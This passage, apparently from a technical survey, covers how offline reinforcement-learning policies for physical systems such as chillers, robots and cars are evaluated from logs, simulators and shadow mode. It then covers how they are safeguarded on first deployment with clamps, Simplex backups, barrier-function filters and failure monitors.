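Here d_π(s, a) is the share of its time that policy π would spend in state s taking action a, and μ(s, a) is the share of the data with that combination. If a policy would spend 30% of its time supplying 44 °F water on humid afternoons, and this combination makes up only 1% of the log, the ratio is 30. If the combination never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite. C is the largest ratio over all combinations, so one poorly covered combination can make C large even if the log covers the rest well.

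Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analysed a method that subtracts a safety margin from each estimate, with a larger margin where there are fewer records. Unless the data come almost entirely from the best policy, the method's shortfall from that policy is at most roughly proportional to √(C/N), where C is the best policy's coefficient and N is the number of records. The same guarantee therefore requires 15 times as many records when C = 30 as when C = 2.

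They also proved a lower limit on the shortfall that applies to every algorithm and grows with C. The reason is easiest to see when coverage is missing completely. Two plants might behave identically at 42 °F, while 48 °F saves energy in one and leaves the building too humid in the other. If the old controller always used 42 °F, the two logs are the same, so any algorithm must treat both plants alike and will be wrong about one. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that an infinite coefficient makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions. An engineer's physical model of the chiller could supply such an assumption.

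Caution reduces how much the log must cover. Many earlier guarantees required it to cover every possible policy, while cautious methods can work with a log that covers one good policy. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the log doesn't have to contain that policy's complete runs, as long as it covers the individual states and actions in them. The network must also be able to represent the values that arise during training. Otherwise, according to *A Tutorial* (2025), errors can accumulate as the algorithm evaluates one policy after another.

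With good enough data, simply copying the recorded actions (behaviour cloning) can be the better choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in problems with a single state, if the best action makes up more than half the records, choosing the most common action gives an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of records. The cautious method's guarantee improves much more slowly. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends always including behaviour cloning as a baseline. The NeoRL benchmark, described in the next section, makes this comparison.

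Before deployment, developers can only estimate C, because d_π depends on where the new policy takes the real plant. Steier recommends estimating coverage anyway and withholding deployment where it is poor. Data from a rule-based controller is difficult to use, since the controller may always issue the same command in the same conditions. Jiang and Xie note that operators of one-step decision systems often randomize decisions slightly to make their logs more useful. In a cooling plant, this would mean occasionally varying setpoints within a range the engineers consider safe.

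### SPIBB keeps the old controller's choice where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that relies on the old controller, called the **baseline**, for actions with little data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state in the dataset. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can redistribute only the remaining probability.

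Suppose the baseline visited a state 200 times and chose 42 °F 120 times, 44 °F 60 times and 46 °F 20 times, matching its usual probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With a threshold of 50 samples, SPIBB keeps 46 °F at 10%, whatever its estimated value. If 44 °F has a higher estimated value than 42 °F, it gets the other 90%. The probability of 48 °F, which the baseline never tried, stays at zero.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

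ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ,

where ρ is the expected total reward. The permitted loss is

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √[ (2/n) × log(2SA·2^S/δ) ] − (predicted gain).

V is the largest possible size of the total reward, n is the count threshold, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The predicted gain is the improvement over the baseline in a model built from the log.

A useful guarantee can require a very large threshold. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, limiting the loss to 10% of V before counting any predicted gain requires n to be about 100 million. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments. With that threshold, the guarantee for a problem of the size above would allow a loss larger than any that could occur, so the evidence for using such small thresholds has to come from experiments. Laroche and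 colleagues repeated theirs 100,000 times with newly generated data and compared both the average results and the worst 1%. SPIBB did better than the competing methods on both measures.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a baseline whose action probabilities are known. A version for neural networks replaces exact counts with estimates, so the finite-state guarantee does not directly apply. Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser rule that lets the policy use a rarely tried action less often than the baseline, but not more often. This rule has no guarantee, but it was safer in most of their experiments.

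Above all, the proof assumes that the plant still behaves as it did when the controller collected the data. SPIBB counts records regardless of their age, so if a chiller has fouled since then, thousands of old records can push an action over the threshold even though its effect has changed. SPIBB would then allow the policy to favour that action based on outdated evidence.

### The price of caution

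If a rule-based controller always issued the same command in a given state, SPIBB reproduces it exactly and saves no energy. More generally, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes data quality as a ceiling on what offline training can achieve. Developers who want a better policy then use **offline-to-online fine-tuning**, in which the policy keeps learning from data it gathers while controlling the system.

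Improvement during fine-tuning is hard to predict. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues trained 16 candidate policies on each dataset from simulated walking robots, using four algorithms with four settings each. During fine-tuning, some policies improved while others stalled or got worse, and changing only the random seed could alter the outcome. They recommend switching between candidates as results come in, which on a real machine would mean giving control to several unproven policies. Their experiments do not establish whether caution caused the poor results.

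The TD3+BC example shows how caution could contribute. Suppose 48 °F does save 100 kWh and the value function now estimates this correctly. The saving still adds only 0.5 to the policy's objective, while moving away from 42 °F subtracts 1.44, so the policy stays where it is. New data collected near 42 °F would do little to change that. CQL has a different problem. Its value estimates are artificially low, and the policy's performance can drop at the start of online learning while those estimates rise to match the real returns, as a later section explains. *Improving TD3-BC* relaxes the behaviour-cloning term during fine-tuning, but if developers do this before the policy has tried 48 °F, a false estimate of the saving can move the policy there as easily as a correct one.

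## What can be known about a policy before it controls anything?

Before a policy controls the plant, developers can evaluate it on logged data, in a simulator and in shadow mode. None of these shows the real plant responding to the policy's commands, so developers have to judge how well the results will carry over to live control.

### Reweighting recorded runs

**Importance sampling** estimates how a new policy would have done by giving more weight to the recorded runs that it would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run with T steps is

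w = [new(a₁|s₁) / old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [new(a_T|s_T) / old(a_T|s_T)],

where new(a|s) and old(a|s) are the probabilities that the two policies choose action a in state s. The estimate is the average of w times the total reward. The plant's responses also affect how likely a run is, but they affect it equally under both policies and cancel out. The method therefore needs no model of the plant.

Its weakness is that the ratios multiply. Suppose the old controller tossed a coin at every step to choose between 42 °F and 44 °F chilled water, and the new policy chooses 44 °F nine times in ten. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when the record shows 44 °F and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when it shows 42 °F. The average ratio is 1, but the average of its square is

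½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 1.64.

The average squared weight determines the **effective sample size**, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single run dominates. In a large log, the effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by the average squared weight. Over 20 steps that average is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000, so 100,000 recorded runs are about as informative as five equally weighted ones.

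Under the new policy, the plant would receive 44 °F at every step in 12% of runs. Under the coin toss, this happens in about one run in a million, so a log of 100,000 runs has less than a one in ten chance of containing such a run. If the log does contain one, that run gets a weight of about 127,000, which is more than all the other runs combined would normally have.

Twenty steps of five minutes each last less than two hours. For a full day of 288 steps, the average squared weight is about 10⁶², and no log could be long enough. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. They point out that it can make importance sampling fail even when a log of moderate size contains enough information to evaluate the policy by another method.

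*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports a test of a candidate policy for treating stroke patients. The records of 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.2%, whereas a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was close to 10¹⁵. The policy was trained with CQL, a cautious method, but still differed too much from the recorded treatments to be evaluated this way.

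If a rule-based controller always supplied 42 °F in a given state, its data contain no runs to reweight when evaluating a policy that would choose 44 °F there.

### Correcting a value function with weights

**Fitted Q evaluation** avoids the product of ratios. It resembles Q-learning, but uses the new policy's own choice in place of the maximum. Each estimate Q(s, a) moves towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

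and developers repeat the update over the log until the estimates settle. The average of Q(s, π(s)) over typical starting states is the policy's estimated score.

Without the maximum, the update no longer favours overestimates, but it still uses estimated values for actions that nobody tried. In the previous section's example, 48 °F had a true value of −520, but the network estimated −400. Fitted Q evaluation of a policy that always supplies 48 °F could return the same −400, because no record in the data would correct it. The developers would then expect the policy to use 100 kWh less than the old controller, which had a value of −500, when it would actually use 20 kWh more.

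A **doubly robust** estimate uses importance weights to correct the value function. For a single step, it is the average over the records of

Q̂(s, π) + w × (r − Q̂(s, a)),

where Q̂(s, π) is the model's prediction averaged over the new policy's choices, and the bracket is the model's error on the recorded action. For longer runs, the calculation works backwards from the last step, and r becomes the reward plus the discounted estimate for the rest of the run.

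In the coin-toss example, suppose the plant uses 10 kWh per step at 42 °F and 9 kWh at 44 °F, but the model predicts 10 and 7. The new policy's true average is −9.1, and the model alone gives −7.3. Half the records show 44 °F, where the weight is 1.8 and the error is −2, so the average correction is −1.8, which brings the doubly robust estimate to −9.1. If the developers also overestimate that weight by 10%, plain importance sampling is off by 0.81 and the model alone by 1.8, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.18. Its error is roughly the product of the errors in the model and the weights, so it is exact on average if either is right.

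Over many steps the ratios multiply again. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that the variance of general methods, including doubly robust ones, grows exponentially with the horizon unless the log contains the full state. If it does, developers can weight each record by the ratio of how often the two policies reach that state and action, which is the ratio used to define the concentrability coefficient. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the best achievable error then grows only polynomially with the horizon. A cooling log may not contain the full state, because heat stored in the walls and dirt in the chiller also affect what happens next.

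Missing information can also bias the estimates. An operator may reduce a chiller's load because a bearing sounds wrong, but the log does not record the sound. If the chiller then performs badly, the low load appears to be the cause. Steier explains that standard estimates cannot separate the effect of the load from that of the bearing, and recommends recording such factors or calculating how far they could shift the result.

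The stroke study also compared a doubly robust estimate with fitted Q evaluation. The two differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. After the reward was adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007. Such agreement is weak evidence when the developers have clipped the largest weights, because clipping shrinks the correction to the model's estimate and so moves the doubly robust estimate towards the model it is supposed to check.

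### A score the policy should exceed

A gate needs a score that the policy will probably exceed, which is more demanding than a best estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how to construct such a **high-confidence lower bound**. Developers rescale the rewards so that no run scores below zero, multiply each run's score by its weight, reduce any result above a ceiling c to c, and take the average. The ceiling can only lower the expected result, so it errs on the side of caution. They then subtract a margin for chance. With Hoeffding's inequality, one standard choice, the margin is

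c × √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of runs and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong.

Suppose every run in the 20-step example earns the full score of 1. With 100,000 runs and δ = 5%, the best ceiling is about 19, and the lower bound is only 0.08. A lower ceiling would remove more of the weight on the new policy's typical runs, and a higher one would increase the margin. Sharper inequalities would raise the bound, but the developers would still have little evidence that the policy is any good.

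The guarantee holds only if developers choose c without looking at the evaluation runs, and it applies to one policy at a time. If they calculate a bound with a 5% chance of error for each of 16 candidates, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 56%. Promoting the candidate with the highest bound makes them more likely to pick one whose bound is wrong. The survey mentions newer bounds that remain valid when developers use them to choose between policies.

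### Why offline scores struggle to pick a winner

Developers usually train many candidate policies but can put only one or two into operation. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built around the problem of choosing among them. They argued that earlier benchmarks made offline reinforcement learning look better than it was, because the data included many exploratory actions and researchers tested finished policies directly in the environment. Real logs are narrower. For example, an urban power network that records one run per week produces 52 a year, and its operators avoid experiments that could harm the system.

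NeoRL covers seven simulated domains, including industrial control and energy storage in buildings. The policies that generated its data mostly took their single preferred action. Developers train on one part of the data, choose a policy using another part, and only then test it in the simulator. Qin and colleagues used different policies to generate the training and validation data, because evaluating a policy on its own training data can bias the result.

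In one study, some offline reinforcement learning methods did worse than behaviour cloning or the policy already in use. The researchers also concluded that the available evaluation methods could hardly select the best policy. Fitted Q evaluation and importance sampling failed, for example, when all the candidates were similarly poor. Selecting a policy requires only that the candidates be ranked correctly, even if every score is wrong, but these methods often got the ranking wrong.

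The result is from 2022, and newer methods may do better. But they will still need some overlap between the new policy's actions and the recorded ones, which narrow logs lack.

### Checking the data before trusting the score

Steier proposes two gates. The **coverage gate** tests whether the log can support any conclusion about the policy. Developers run the policy in a learned model of the plant and train a classifier to distinguish the resulting states and actions from the recorded ones. They use the classifier's probabilities to weight each record. The policy passes if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, the 99th-percentile weight is at most 30 and the 95th-percentile leverage is at most 0.5. Leverage measures how much a fitted value depends on a single record, and it approaches 1 where there are few similar records.

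The **certificate gate** comes next. A certificate is an upper limit, calculated from the data, on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. Developers deploy the policy only if that limit is within their tolerance.

In Steier's worked example, a policy crosses a 10 × 10 grid in up to 30 moves, and the log holds 5,000 runs of random movement. The policy fails the coverage gate on all three measures, with an effective sample size of 74, a 99th-percentile weight of 115 and leverage of 0.81. After 200 more runs, the effective sample size is 312, the 99th-percentile weight is 21 and leverage is 0.42, so the policy passes. Its certificate is 0.12, within the tolerance of 0.15.

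The additional runs worked because the candidate policy was in control, with some random moves added, and so visited the states the log had missed. On a real plant, the policy would have to take control to pass a gate it is supposed to pass before taking control. Varying the old controller's setpoints would be safer but might not reach the same states.

The gates have other weaknesses. Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults and provides no code or data for the example. The gate depends most on the learned model where the log has little data, which is also where the model is least reliable. The procedure clips the weights before it checks them, so a developer who clips at 30 cannot fail the weight test. The certificate also compares the policy with the best possible one, not with the current controller. If the current controller is 0.05 short of the best, a policy certified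 to within 0.12 of the best could be worse than the current controller.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

To check whether simulated results carry over to reality, researchers run the same policies in the simulator and on the real machine. They usually report the **Pearson correlation**, r, between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A simulator can have a high r even if all its scores are ten points too low.

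A second measure, **mean maximum rank violation**, reflects how badly a simulator misorders policies. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it by finding, for each policy, the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averaging these differences across all policies. If a simulator ranks only two policies, with real success rates of 60% and 80%, and reverses them, the result is 0.2.

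Developers often report that results from their own robot simulators agree well with results on real robots. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of r = 0.91 across three tasks. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a policy that packs soft toys did best after 5,000 training iterations and had declined sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. The developers could therefore have used simulation to decide when to stop training, although each comparison used only 16 to 27 runs.

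A simulator can rank policies correctly even if its estimates of their success rates are wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, except for one policy on one task, but the simulator still ranked the policies correctly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), whose simulator is itself a learned model, reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, with the simulated scores slightly higher. Such biases matter little when developers are choosing between policies, but they matter at a gate with a fixed pass mark. If the mark is 90%, a policy with a real success rate of 95% fails when the simulator scores it ten points too low, and a policy with a real success rate of 85% passes when the simulator scores it ten points too high.

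Some simulators have been checked very little against real robots. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulated results with real ones on one task and three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators in a broader test, using five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks in simulation and reality, then changed the conditions in four ways, carrying out 1,115 runs on real robots. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real scores.

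| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, blur and colour | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Position of objects | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not tested | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

VLA-Arena predicted the effect of new wording almost perfectly but predicted the effect of changes in appearance poorly, so a single average can hide a serious weakness. With only five policies, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the eleven individual results reach it.

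In the same study, unfamiliar objects reduced the real robots' performance most, followed by new positions, and REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, new positions reduced performance most, so developers who relied on VLA-Arena might have worked on the wrong weakness. Briefly fine-tuning the policies on REALM data raised REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, but according to the study, too much fine-tuning ties policies to fixed movements and hides how well they generalise.

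### Choosing only controllers that the model can predict

A correlation describes the policies that researchers have already run on the real machine. A new policy may reach states that the simulator models incorrectly, as happened with the hotel simulator of Ali and colleagues. *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (Krishnan and Deka, 2026) addresses this by testing a learned model separately for each controller. The controllers share a fixed structure and have four to six adjustable settings, which the model takes as input.

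One method runs controllers with randomly chosen settings from several starting states. It keeps the settings for which the model's worst error over 12 steps is at most 15%, and these settings define a region. It then draws new settings from inside the region, repeats the test and shrinks the region around those that pass. Next, it retrains the model on data from the remaining region and accepts the region once at least 95% of 1,500 fresh settings pass. After the region is accepted, an optimiser uses the model to choose a controller only from within it.

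In simulations that included pendulums and a robot arm, the chosen controllers stabilised every system from the starting state tested, though the arm needed a looser error limit of 20%. Krishnan and Deka stress that passing the test shows accurate prediction, not stability. The test covers twelve steps, about half a second in these systems, so it could miss a slow drift. A region can also be accepted when up to one in twenty of its sampled settings fail.

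The method is hard to use on a real plant because each test requires running the true closed loop. Krishnan and Deka ran their tests in simulators, but on a chiller the developers would have to give control to thousands of untried controllers. It would be more realistic to use the method to check a fast learned model against a slower simulator that engineers already trust.

### What a shadow log can show

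In shadow mode, developers record the live inputs, the new policy's proposed command, the acting controller's command and the readings that follow. They also record whether the proposal arrived in time and whether it would have broken a constraint. Some developers also train the policy during this stage.

The log also shows how often the two controllers disagree, but this is a poor score because disagreement is not necessarily error. A policy must depart from a wasteful controller to save energy, for example. On a road, a driver behind a parked van may be able either to wait or to pass, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that comparisons with a recorded driver often penalise valid alternatives. Engineers therefore have to examine the disagreements, starting with the largest, and decide which command was better. In many cases they cannot tell from the log, because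 nobody carried out the policy's command.

Close agreement with the human driver in shadow mode does not establish that a policy is safe. Suppose a driving policy's steering would move the car 2 cm too far to the left at every step. In shadow mode the human keeps the car centred, so the log shows the same 2 cm difference each time, which looks harmless. If the policy were in control and never corrected itself, the car would be a metre off course after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten steps per second.

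A shadow log can still support some of the earlier methods. It records the new policy's choice in each live state, so developers can see where the policy would issue commands outside the range of the old records. If the acting controller varies its commands slightly at random, developers can also use the log to calculate up-to-date importance weights. Without that variation, running in shadow mode for longer adds no evidence about the effects of other commands.

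### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

Driving researchers call a test **open-loop** when the policy plans a path from recorded inputs but its plan does not move the car. The plan does not move the car in shadow mode either. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that such tests cannot measure how errors accumulate, how the policy interacts with other road users or whether it can recover.

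In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a test of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. They first looked at path error, the distance between the planned path and the recorded driver's path. Across seven methods, they calculated a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, but recalculating it from the scores they list gives about −0.14. Perfect prediction would give −1, and neither figure is statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

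A policy can match the recorded path without taking the scene into account. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple network achieved leading results on a standard open-loop benchmark using only the car's own speed and acceleration. A car usually keeps moving much as it already was, so extrapolating its current motion scores well on most of the recorded steps.

NAVSIM, a better-designed open-loop score, predicted closed-loop performance much better. It checks a planned four-second path for collisions, departures from the drivable area and progress along the route, while other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Across eight methods, its rank correlation with the closed-loop Bench2Drive score was 0.90. Its remaining ranking errors still matter for choosing a policy. SafeDrive scored best on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and ranked third in NAVSIM, but ranked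 only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SafeDrive's caution, since Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. Progress along the route correlated more strongly with the closed-loop score (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45).

These figures come from a small set of published results, and the closed-loop reference is a simulator. They show how well one kind of test predicts another, but not how well a policy performs on real roads.

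*DriveE2E* (2025) also found that open-loop error only partly predicted closed-loop performance, using simulated scenes built from real traffic. VAD had the smallest open-loop error, but UniAD drove best in closed loop. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst. Open-loop scores can therefore help developers discard poor candidates even when they cannot identify the best one. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across different designs. Open-loop scores may therefore be more useful for comparing successive versions of a policy than for choosing between unrelated ones.

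*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one test on real logs with one closed-loop test in which other road users react. Each test covers weaknesses in the other, but both could still miss the same rare event.

### A quantity that shadow mode did recover

Open-loop data can be used to answer narrower questions accurately. In *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such data to adjust the stiffness of a robot arm. The policy chooses target positions, and a conventional controller pulls the arm towards them like a spring. If the policy commands larger movements than the human demonstrator did, lowering the stiffness can compensate.

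Yang and colleagues first use demonstration data to fit a small model of how commands move the arm. They then run the frozen policy on recorded observations, without carrying out its actions, and use the model to estimate the effort and energy those actions would require. They calculate the largest scaling factor s, up to 1, that keeps both within limits taken from the demonstrations, and multiply the stiffness by s². If the actions would require 1.25 times the permitted effort, and the energy limit does not require a smaller s, then s is 0.8 and the stiffness falls to 64% of its original value.

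The study's "shadow mode" runs the policy on recordings instead of live inputs. As a check, the policy then controlled a simulated arm, and the stiffness factor was recalculated from the actions it carried out. On three groups of tasks, shadow mode gave stiffness factors of 0.699, 0.461 and 0.531, compared with 0.646, 0.460 and 0.546 in closed loop, a difference of at most about 0.05. Average success was also nearly identical, at 87.9% and 88.0%.

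The agreement probably arises because the stiffness factor summarises the typical size of many commands, which can stay similar even when individual runs drift into different states. The method did not have to predict where the arm would go or which runs would fail, and about one run in eight still failed after the adjustment. On four tasks with a real robot, the adjustment raised the policy's success rate from 50% to 73%, with ten trials per task. Yang and colleagues did not recalculate the factor in closed loop in these trials, so the results support the chosen stiffness but do not test whether shadow mode and closed-loop operation give the same factor on real hardware.

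## What limits apply when the policy first controls the real system?

The first hours of live control are an experiment, even after a successful run in shadow mode. Developers limit the possible damage by restricting the policy's commands and the conditions in which it runs. They also let a simpler controller, a filter or a person override the policy.

### Narrow commands and familiar conditions

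The simplest limit is a **clamp**, which replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. If a chilled-water setpoint must stay between 41 °F and 43 °F, a command of 48 °F becomes 43 °F. A **rate limit** restricts how much a command can change from one step to the next, for example to half a degree every five minutes. A sudden error then reaches the machine slowly enough for someone to notice.

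Both limits check commands one at a time, and a series of permitted commands can still cause a failure. The driving policy in the previous section steered the car only 2 cm too far left at each step, which any reasonable clamp would allow. A rate limit can also slow an emergency response, so the backup controller usually needs to be exempt from it. A trial between 41 °F and 43 °F provides no evidence about how the policy behaves at 48 °F. The next section covers how developers decide when to widen the range.

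Developers can also restrict the operating domain. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a planned flight test in which a neural network controls an aircraft following another. The network has control only inside the test range, after the pilot arrives and before the pilot leaves. The team plans every scenario in advance and leaves buffer space for an onboard safety pilot to recover the aircraft. Automatic collision avoidance and a geofence, a software boundary around the permitted airspace, can override the network. The team also plans to test both systems with a scripted controller in place of the network, so that it can trigger an override on purpose.

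### The last moment for the backup to act

The **Simplex architecture** combines a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified, a simpler backup controller and a decision module that switches between them. It was first proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the high-performance controller can be complex and adaptive because the backup and the decision module provide the safety guarantee.

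The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour, that has not hit anything yet but that no controller can stop in time.

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes act 0.2 s after the backup takes over. The vehicle needs

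- 10 × 0.2 = 2 m before the brakes act
- 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop.

The backup must therefore take over no later than 12 m from the obstacle. At 20 m/s this minimum distance is 44 m, so a fixed switching distance is safe only up to the speed the developers chose it for.

The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 s, the vehicle travels 1 m between checks, and the module must switch as soon as the distance falls below 13 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general rule, which shrinks the recoverable region according to how far the state could move in one time step.

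For many machines, no simple formula describes the recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the decision module predicts the next state under the policy's command and simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated backup reaches a safe state without breaking a constraint. This can work even with an unreliable backup planner, because the system can follow the last plan that passed the check.

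### Returning control and rolling back

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently after taking over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can return control to the network and retrain it to correct the behaviour that caused the takeover. But if control returns too early, the two controllers may keep alternating, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make the system unstable.

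*Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds a braking controller to a small racing car whose network had learned to avoid walls but had never encountered a person on the track. The braking controller takes over when a laser scanner detects anything within 1.2 distance units ahead. Normal driving resumes only after six consecutive readings above that distance, so one noisy reading cannot end a stop. The system also freezes an idle controller's memory when its inputs would be meaningless, because the controller could otherwise resume from a corrupt state.

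A backup takes over within moments, whereas rolling back to an earlier version of the policy changes which version runs from then on. Developers have to restore the earlier version's limits and monitors too, because an alarm threshold that suits one version may not suit another. They also need to check that version against current conditions, because the plant may have changed since it last ran. The backup can run the plant during these checks.

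The new policy's software must not be able to block the switch to the backup controller. Nesti and colleagues keep the backup, the safety monitor and the connections to sensors and motors in an isolated part of the computer, so the backup can still act if the policy's network crashes or responds too late.

### A filter that changes the command as little as possible

A **safety filter** adjusts an unsafe command instead of handing control to another controller. One common type uses a **control barrier function**, h, which is positive inside the region where the system can stay safe and zero at its edge. At every moment, the filter requires

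dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. At the edge, h is zero and must not fall. Further inside, h can fall, but only at a rate of at most αh, so it cannot cross zero.

For the vehicle, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the commanded acceleration, which is negative when braking. Ignoring the delay for now, a suitable function is h = d − v²/10, the distance that would remain after full braking. Since d shrinks at rate v and v changes at rate a, the condition becomes

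a ≤ −5 + 5αh/v.

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate at a distance of 20 m. At 14 m it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake fully. The filter selects the command that minimizes (a − a_policy)² among those that satisfy the condition. At 14 m, it therefore increases a policy command to brake at 1 m/s² to 3 m/s², but leaves a command to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged.

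Developers can allow for the 0.2 s delay by applying the condition to the state they expect when the command takes effect. At a steady 10 m/s, the filter then requires full braking at 12 m, the same distance at which the Simplex backup must take over.

The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 20 m, α = 0.5 requires braking at 2.5 m/s², while α = 2 allows acceleration at 5 m/s². A small α gives a smoother stop, but the filter interferes with the policy more often. The filter changes the current command as little as possible, which does not guarantee the smallest loss of performance over the whole trip.

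Choosing h is the hard part. If h were the distance d, the condition would not contain a, because a command changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. At every point in the safe region, at least one available command must also satisfy the condition. Full braking always does so in this example, but Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large region with this property the key challenge for this type of filter.

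### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and likely failure

No simple formula defines an unsafe state for a robot that folds towels using camera images. Developers can instead use a monitor that checks for signs of trouble and, if it finds any, stops the robot or alerts a person.

One such sign is **ensemble disagreement**, the difference between the outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The outputs tend to be similar on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones, but the networks can also make the same error because they share the data. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes in its comparison a monitor that tracks changes in how much three policies disagree about position.

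In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combined two learned failure scores. For the first, they trained a network on observations from successful runs to imitate a fixed random network. It imitates accurately on familiar observations and poorly on unfamiliar ones. For the second, they sampled many action sequences from the policy and measured how scattered they were. This score stays low when the actions fall into a few clear alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, but rises when they form no clear pattern.

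A policy can still succeed when an input is unfamiliar. One earlier method that checked only for unfamiliar observations raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs in the same tests. Römer and colleagues therefore added up each score over a short recent period and raised an alarm only when both totals were too high. They tested this on three simulated and two real robot tasks, some with altered objects or starting positions.

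| Scores needed for an alarm | Type of threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of detection, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | One band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | One constant limit | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Separate limit at each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

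False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the monitor detects most failures. If a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, the monitor with 91% detection would catch about 46 of those failures but also interrupt about 330 successful runs, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. With the threshold that triggers fewer alarms, it would catch 36 failures and interrupt about 150 successful runs.

The last row of the table also shows why early detection is a poor measure by itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor can achieve a low detection time by flagging every run immediately. Detecting a failure also does not guarantee that someone can prevent it. The surgical study tested its monitors on recorded runs and counted alarms raised after a failure had begun, so it does not show whether intervening would have helped.

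### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

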